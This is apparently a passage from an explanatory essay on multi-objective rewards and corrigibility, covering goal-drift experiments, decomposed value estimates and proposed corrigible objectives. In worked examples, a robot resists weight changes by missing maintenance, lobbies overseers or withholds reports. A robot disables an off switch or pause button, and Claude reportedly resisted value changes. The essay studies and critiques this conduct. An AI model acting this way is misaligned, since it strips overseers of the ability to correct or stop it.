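The new rule gives the model credit for brevity only when the answer is correct, whereas the plain sum scores a short wrong answer the same as a long correct one. The value of one quantity now depends on the other, as with the drug and its syringe.

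With this rule, GDPO training raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME accuracy from 55.4% to 57.7%, and 12.3% of the model's responses were too long. GRPO with the same rule reached 53.3%, with 29.2% too long. Changing the rule added 4.6 points to GDPO's accuracy, and using GDPO instead of GRPO added 4.4, so how the rewards depended on each other mattered about as much as how the training normalised them. Lowering the weight on length now relaxed the limit steadily, as a developer would expect.

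### Keeping two quantities on target

Training on several scores doesn't ensure that a model can balance several quantities when a user asks it to. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested this with simple simulations in which a model chose how much of a resource to consume or harvest at each step. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, for ten trials of 100 steps each on every test.

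In the main test, the model had to keep two independent levels near a target of 100. Random changes raised and lowered both levels. The model could raise either level by consuming more, but if a level was too high, the model could only wait. At every step, it saw the current levels and the rewards for its last action. The rewards fell when a level was too far above or below the target. An easier version had one level. In another test, the model could harvest up to 10 units a step, divided between two resources, with each further unit of a resource worth less than the one before. In a fourth test, it had to harvest a crop without exhausting it.

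Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to manage. With two, they often did well for a while and then pushed one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began consuming 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, then 25, and was consuming 325 units per step by step 99. The second level finished 10,978 above its target of 100, while the first finished 3 above its target.

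In the harvesting test, Claude 3.5 Haiku started one run with a fairly even split. From step 11 on, it took 10 units of the first resource and none of the second at every step. It finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second, when an even split would have given it 615 of each. Adding a sentence to the prompt that recommended balance helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still spent almost all of one run harvesting a single resource.

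In the crop test, GPT-4o mini harvested too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much, but neither ran out of control.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their logs but report no failure rates. In a post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta defend looking at individual runs because failures start at different steps, and averages look balanced if some runs favour the first resource and others the second. That is a good reason not to average the quantities, but the researchers could still count the failed runs. The tests show that these failures happen, but without a count we can't tell how often.

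### Maximising or copying

Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret the failures as a sign that language models are biased towards maximising one objective without limit, even though they appear to balance several. The models may instead have lost track of a long conversation.

Forgetting alone probably doesn't explain the failures. They began when the conversation was still far shorter than the models could handle. Each step restated the current levels, so a model could have chosen well from the latest message alone. The failures also followed regular patterns and didn't look random.

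But the logs don't look much like maximising either. Overshooting the target lowered the reward, so a model maximising its reward would have stopped. A model maximising its consumption of the second resource could have requested a million units at once, because the supply was unlimited, but GPT-4o mini raised its request by 5 at a time. In another run, with the second level more than 200 above its target, the same model requested 10 units, then 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The right amount was zero each time, and a model maximising consumption would not have reduced its requests.

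Both sequences look more like a model continuing a pattern in its own recent actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose listed this among their possible explanations from the start, and the abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* makes it the main hypothesis. The abstract doesn't explain why the problem appears only when there are several objectives, though a longer list of past actions may offer more patterns to copy. The task doesn't require any memory, so researchers could test the role of the history by showing the model only the latest levels. If the runaway consumption stopped, that would show that the history was causing it.

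Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that adding up scores linearly during training may have led the models to favour extremes, and that curved utility functions would lead them to balance their objectives. This is possible, but they didn't compare models trained in the two ways. Copying would also explain the countdown, whereas a preference for extremes would not.

### Newer models and inherited mistakes

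Another experiment supports the copying explanation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated share portfolio with one assigned goal, either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, while news and emails pushed them towards the other. All four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, drifted from their assigned goal to some extent. The drift was associated with a growing tendency to copy earlier patterns as the conversation got longer. Stronger instructions reduced the drift, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

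In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the portfolio test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When told to maximise profit, all the newer models kept to that goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted. This is encouraging, but each model was given one goal and told to ignore the other, so a model could pass this test and still be bad at balancing two quantities.

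The newer models did worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason before acting, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

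In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 32 steps, then kept pursuing it for ten more steps when it should have switched to profit. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the low-emission shares they had inherited, despite instructions to use the whole budget, including existing holdings.

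## Keeping the quantities separate so that people can inspect and correct the agent

A low score can show that an agent is doing badly, but not whether it neglected one quantity, misjudged another or followed weights that nobody would endorse. Some researchers therefore want agents to keep their measured quantities separate until they choose an action. People could then see which trade-off the agent made, change it without retraining the agent, and decide for themselves when a trade-off is new. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley hope that such an agent could explain, for example, that going left takes a few seconds longer than going right but halves the chance of hitting someone. An agent that has only ever received a single number cannot work out the separate effects on time and safety from that number.

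### Five complaints about hand-tuned rewards

Engineers usually tune a scalar reward by trial and error until the agent's behaviour is acceptable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) lists five objections to this approach.

- The search is partly blind. Engineers stop at the first acceptable result and may never see a much better compromise.
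- The wrong people decide. Engineers have to guess what a government wants from a reservoir, and also how a new reward will change the agent's behaviour. Doubling the reward for electricity need not double the electricity.
- The agent's choices are hard to explain.
- Some preferences do not fit a sum of rewards.
- People change their minds, and the agent then needs retraining.

They illustrate the third complaint with a hypothetical household robot that has broken a vase. If asked why it didn't swerve, an agent with a single value estimate can only report that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. An agent with separate estimates could report that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%.

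As evidence for the first complaint, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a vehicle clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The later one compared policies from several utility functions and found some better ones. A longer search over scalar rewards might have found some of these too, but the engineers in the earlier study could not have known what they had missed. The fourth complaint is weaker, because a scalar reward with enough memory can express many preferences that a plain weighted sum cannot.

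### Review and adjust

*Scalar reward is not enough* proposes a cycle for correcting agents after deployment. The agent first learns a set of policies that includes an optimal policy for every utility function its users might have. It then selects and follows the policy that fits their current preferences. An overseer reviews the results after an incident or at regular intervals. The next step depends on the fault, as the vase example shows.

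| What the review finds | What has to change |
|---|---|
| The estimates were right, but the vase was worth a 0.5% risk to the dog | The choice of policy, without retraining |
| The agent overestimated the risk to the dog | The estimates, through more training |
| The robot frightened the dog, and no quantity covers fear | The list of quantities, and so the system itself |

Some of this correction can happen while the agent is working. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent from 2023 that watches its user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, updates its model of what the user wants and switches to another policy it has already learned. This is fast, but the agent can't tell from a frown which quantity the user is unhappy about.

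The agent should also notice when it faces a trade-off that nobody has considered. In an example from *Scalar reward is not enough*, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. It should ask a responsible person or, if it can't reach one, shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for later review.

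An agent could recognise such cases by keeping a range of values for each weight. Suppose a manager's past choices imply that avoiding one near-miss is worth between 8 and 87.5 parcels. A detour that avoids 0.1 near-misses and reduces deliveries by half a parcel is worthwhile at both ends of the range, so the delivery robot can take it without asking the manager. If the detour reduces deliveries by 5 parcels, it is worthwhile only if avoiding a near-miss is worth more than 50 parcels, so the robot should ask.

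This works only for quantities the objective already includes. If the factory's objective doesn't cover animals, the system treats the parrot as just an obstacle and detects no new trade-off. *Scalar reward is not enough* also concedes that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers or act for reasons too complex for them to follow, but argues that trying to oversee it is still better than not trying.

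### Separate estimates for each quantity

To explain a trade-off, an agent has to predict each quantity separately. Many reinforcement learning agents contain a network that predicts the return from each action. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train this network to make one prediction for each component of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum, the predictions combine into the usual one:

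Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected return from component i alone. The agent still improves its policy using the total, Q(s, a), so people can see the breakdown while the objective stays scalar. This weakens the transparency argument for abandoning scalar reward.

Learning several predictions is harder than learning one. A simple version of the method did worse than the standard algorithm across eight simulated tasks. With two changes, one of which handles conflicts between the components' updates, it did slightly better on average.

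MacGlashan and colleagues also measure a component's influence, which is how much the next improvement to the agent's action would change without that component. Even a large component can have little influence if the agent receives it no matter what the agent does. In one run, a simulated two-legged robot crossed rough ground, and the reward for moving forward had the most influence nearly all the time. The penalty for falling had the most influence when the robot was about to drop into a pit, and again when it got stuck. The researchers could tell from this that the stuck robot preferred standing still to risking a fall, and might need to explore more.

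The estimates describe only the current policy. If the delivery robot normally takes quiet streets, its estimate for the busy street assumes that the robot will return to quiet ones afterwards. The company can use the estimates to rescore the current policy under new weights, but finding the best policy for those weights may require more training, unless the agent learned a set of policies in advance. Learning a set takes more computing power, and the amount needed grows with the number of quantities.

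People cannot be sure what objective a trained network has learned just by reading its estimates. A robot's estimate of near-misses would fall if the robot avoided pedestrians, but it would also fall if the robot avoided places where its camera works well, because the camera would then miss more near-misses.

### Why an agent might resist new weights

Changing a trade-off also requires the agent to allow the change. An agent that judges the future by its current formula has a reason to avoid changes to its weights, whether it or someone else would make them. Letting everyone read the weights doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose the company wants to lower the near-miss penalty from 20 to 5, which would move the robot from the careful plan to the fast one. By the current weights, the robot would then score 3 points an hour instead of 6. It would score higher by missing its appointment with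 the technician, as long as doing so lowered its score by less than 3 points an hour.

If the robot instead scores itself by whatever weights people set later, it has a reason to influence their choice. If the company lowered the near-miss penalty to 5, the robot's best plan would score 7.5 instead of 6, so the robot would gain by persuading the company to care less about near-misses.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests an agent that maximises expected satisfaction across its present and future utility functions, and so might accept new goals. Suppose scores under the robot's future weights count for three quarters of the combined score. If the company lowers the penalty to 5, the fast plan scores 3 under the old weights and 7.5 under the new ones, for a combined 6.4. The robot accepts the change because it would score only 6 without it. If the company instead raises the penalty to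 40, the careful plan scores 6 under the old weights and 5 under the new ones, for a combined score of about 5.3, so the robot resists. Unless the designer rescales the scores, such an agent will accept looser standards more readily than stricter ones.

Another approach, utility indifference, compensates the agent for exactly what it would lose from the change, here 3 points an hour. The robot then has no reason to prevent or encourage the change. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that counteracts the incentive to resist, and proves that the layer works in a large class of model worlds without hostile forces. In these worlds, the agent also has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer.

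People disagree about how much this matters for language models. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that corrigibility problems have basically not affected the behaviour of language-model agents, and that experiments which seem to show them have other explanations. One possible reason, according to *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, is that much of the pressure to resist correction comes from having a goal to preserve, and current models may not be optimising for anything. The paper predicts that this will change as developers make models more goal-directed to improve their performance.

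In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude resisted attempts to change its values. Critics objected that safety researchers would have been alarmed by either result, since a model that gives in is easy to corrupt. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* replies that for almost a decade researchers had been asking for AI systems that do not resist such changes. Both sides have a point, because an agent that anyone can correct is safe only if the right people control it.

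### Nayebi's five terms

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds acceptance of correction into the agent's objective. The proposal starts from a 2015 definition, under which a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent or seek its own shutdown, creates only successors that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task.

Nayebi models this as a game. The agent can act immediately, propose an action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either approves the action or switches the agent off. The agent and the person may each see only part of the situation. The agent's objective has five terms, in descending order of weight.

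| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
| Caution | 0 if the agent's action leaves a set of extra goals as achievable as before, down to −1 if not |
| Task | Between −B and B |

The terms form a weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart to imitate a priority order:

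α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the size of the smallest side-effect penalty above zero. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. An agent that waits scores at least −10, even if it lies, has the largest possible side effects and fails at its task. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −11. A lie lowers the score by 44 points, while the caution and task terms together can change it by at most 23. The smallest side effect lowers the score by 2.1 points, and the task term can raise it by at most 2.

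Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and pursues the task only within those limits. The proof assumes that the task term is bounded and that a truthful message without side effects is always available.

A corrigible agent can still do harm. If an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the person approves everything, the outcome is worth −2. To guarantee a benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever that looks better on the available evidence, and that shutting down does no harm on average.

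Another result in the paper is that no single scalar reward can ensure corrigibility if the agent can overwrite its future rewards with a large constant. Nayebi presents the five terms as a way to avoid this problem. But the terms also add up to a single number, and an agent that could overwrite that number would have the same incentive to do so. The protection comes from what the terms reward and how large their weights are, not from keeping them separate.

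### Learned terms and longer tasks

The guarantees weaken when networks have to learn the terms. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem limits the largest error across all possible histories. A network that is accurate on average could still badly misjudge truthfulness in a rare situation, and a capable planner might seek out that situation.

Longer tasks are a bigger problem because the reward for obedience can give a robot a reason to disobey. With the weights above, a robot earns 56 points in every round in which it waits and tells the truth. If it earns nothing once someone switches it off, it has a reason to stay on. Disabling the switch loses the robot up to 112 points once but preserves 56 points in every later round, which is worthwhile if the discount factor is above two thirds.

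The proof avoids this by requiring a low discount factor, which Nayebi puts at one third or less. That limit still seems too high, because the calculation raises the weight on caution without raising the higher weights, which have to stay above it. Accounting for those increases brings the limit below 0.1, so the agent would care about little beyond the current round. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping every round's total shrinks the penalty for disabling the switch as well as the later gains.

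Attackers might also rewrite the agent. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. It is more practical to check whether the agent violates them within a limited number of steps.

The version published in 2026 adds the suggestion that one of the extra goals under caution could be keeping the agent's values and weights as they are. The agent would then lose points for changing them or for getting a person to change them. It would also lose points for blocking a change that people were about to make, because Nayebi measures the penalty against what would happen if the agent did nothing.

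This neutrality is useful, but it conflicts with the review-and-adjust cycle. Suppose the robot notices that its weights led to a bad decision. If it reports this and the company changes the weights, the robot loses caution points, but it can keep those points by saying nothing, which counts as truthful.

### The cost of strict priority

Because the weights imitate a strict priority order, Nayebi's agent can pursue its task only through options that score perfectly on the other four terms. Suppose one of the delivery robot's extra goals is to travel as far as possible. Every delivery drains the battery a little, which reduces how far the robot could travel. If the caution penalty for this is 0.1, a delivery loses 2.1 points and gains at most 2, so the robot would propose staying in the depot instead.

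The company could drop that goal, but every goal it drops removes a possible warning about side effects. Nayebi also suggests ignoring penalties below a set margin, so the agent would be cautious only when a penalty reaches that margin.

Truthfulness has a similar drawback. The robot loses 44 points for a false statement even if it believed the statement, while helping with the task gains it at most 2. The robot would therefore withhold a useful warning if the warning had more than about a 4.5% chance of being wrong. It could still report what its camera shows, because it can be certain of that.

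Deference is the term that takes the most human time. The agent asks for approval before every action, so a robot that makes one decision a minute would ask 480 times in an eight-hour shift. Someone who answers that many requests will probably start approving them by habit, which would violate the assumption behind the guarantee of benefit.

### Who sets the weights

*Scalar reward is not enough* points out that the engineers of a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for how people use it. Keeping the quantities separate lets engineers leave the choice of weights to other people, but those people may disagree.

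Work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect diverse values, offers ways to combine their views. Vamplew and colleagues describe agents that treat each affected person's or group's utility as a separate objective. One option is the generalised Gini rule, which sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight:

G = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ↑, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ

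Another is Nash welfare, which multiplies the n utilities and takes the nth root:

N = (v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose the fast plan has a utility of 9 for the company and 1 for local residents, while the careful plan has 5 and 4. The Gini weights are 0.7 for the worse-off party and 0.3 for the other. The last two columns show the results if the company reports its utilities on a scale ten times as large.

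| Rule | Fast | Careful | Fast, rescaled | Careful, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 91 | 54 |
| Gini | 3.4 | 4.3 | 27.7 | 17.8 |
| Nash | 3.0 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14.1 |

Rescaling reverses the Gini ranking but not the Nash ranking, so the company can't gain influence under the Nash rule by using bigger numbers. But the Nash rule depends on where each scale starts, so someone still has to decide what counts as zero. If residents add 10 to both of their original utilities, the fast plan wins by 9.9 to 8.4.

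The people affected could also vote on a set of policies, but voting takes time and has well-known problems. A fuller approach would give each person their own utility function over shared quantities, such as parcels and near-misses, and then combine the results. The agent could switch policies as people's views changed. Vamplew and colleagues knew of no such agent in 2024. They considered one dataset of human feedback a major step towards one, although all of its content was in English and came from online workers.

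### An objective based on human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid asking what people want. Their agent tries to increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which goals they actually have. A person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ_g V(g)²

Here V(g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g when they pursue it. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A choice between two certain results gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gives log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

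The agent combines everyone's power at each moment as

U = −(Σₕ 1/Xₕ)^η

where h stands for each person and η is slightly above 1, which discourages trading power at one time for power at another. The agent then adds up the discounted values of U over time. If Alice and Bob each have two certain options, the sum in brackets is 1. Taking away Alice's choice raises her part to 1, so the sum stays above 1 however many options Bob gains. No benefit to Bob can make up for removing Alice's last choice.

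The agent also allows for human mistakes by limiting how many options it offers, because people choose less accurately from a long menu. Under the paper's formula, someone who picks the right one of two buttons 95% of the time would get about 18 buttons. They would then press the right one only about half the time, so the metric still gives variety a lot of weight.

In a small simulated grid world, a locked door kept a person out of part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without information about where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the test had only one person and one obstacle.

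The objective doesn't need weights for people's goals, but designers still choose how strongly it favours equality, reliability and the future. They must also decide which goals are possible and who counts as a person. The agent chooses better actions more often, instead of always choosing the best one, to limit the damage from anything the metric misses.

Heitzig and Potham report several side effects. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. It would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it considered itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. But the robot acts on its own estimate of human power, and people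 need the pause button most when that estimate is wrong.
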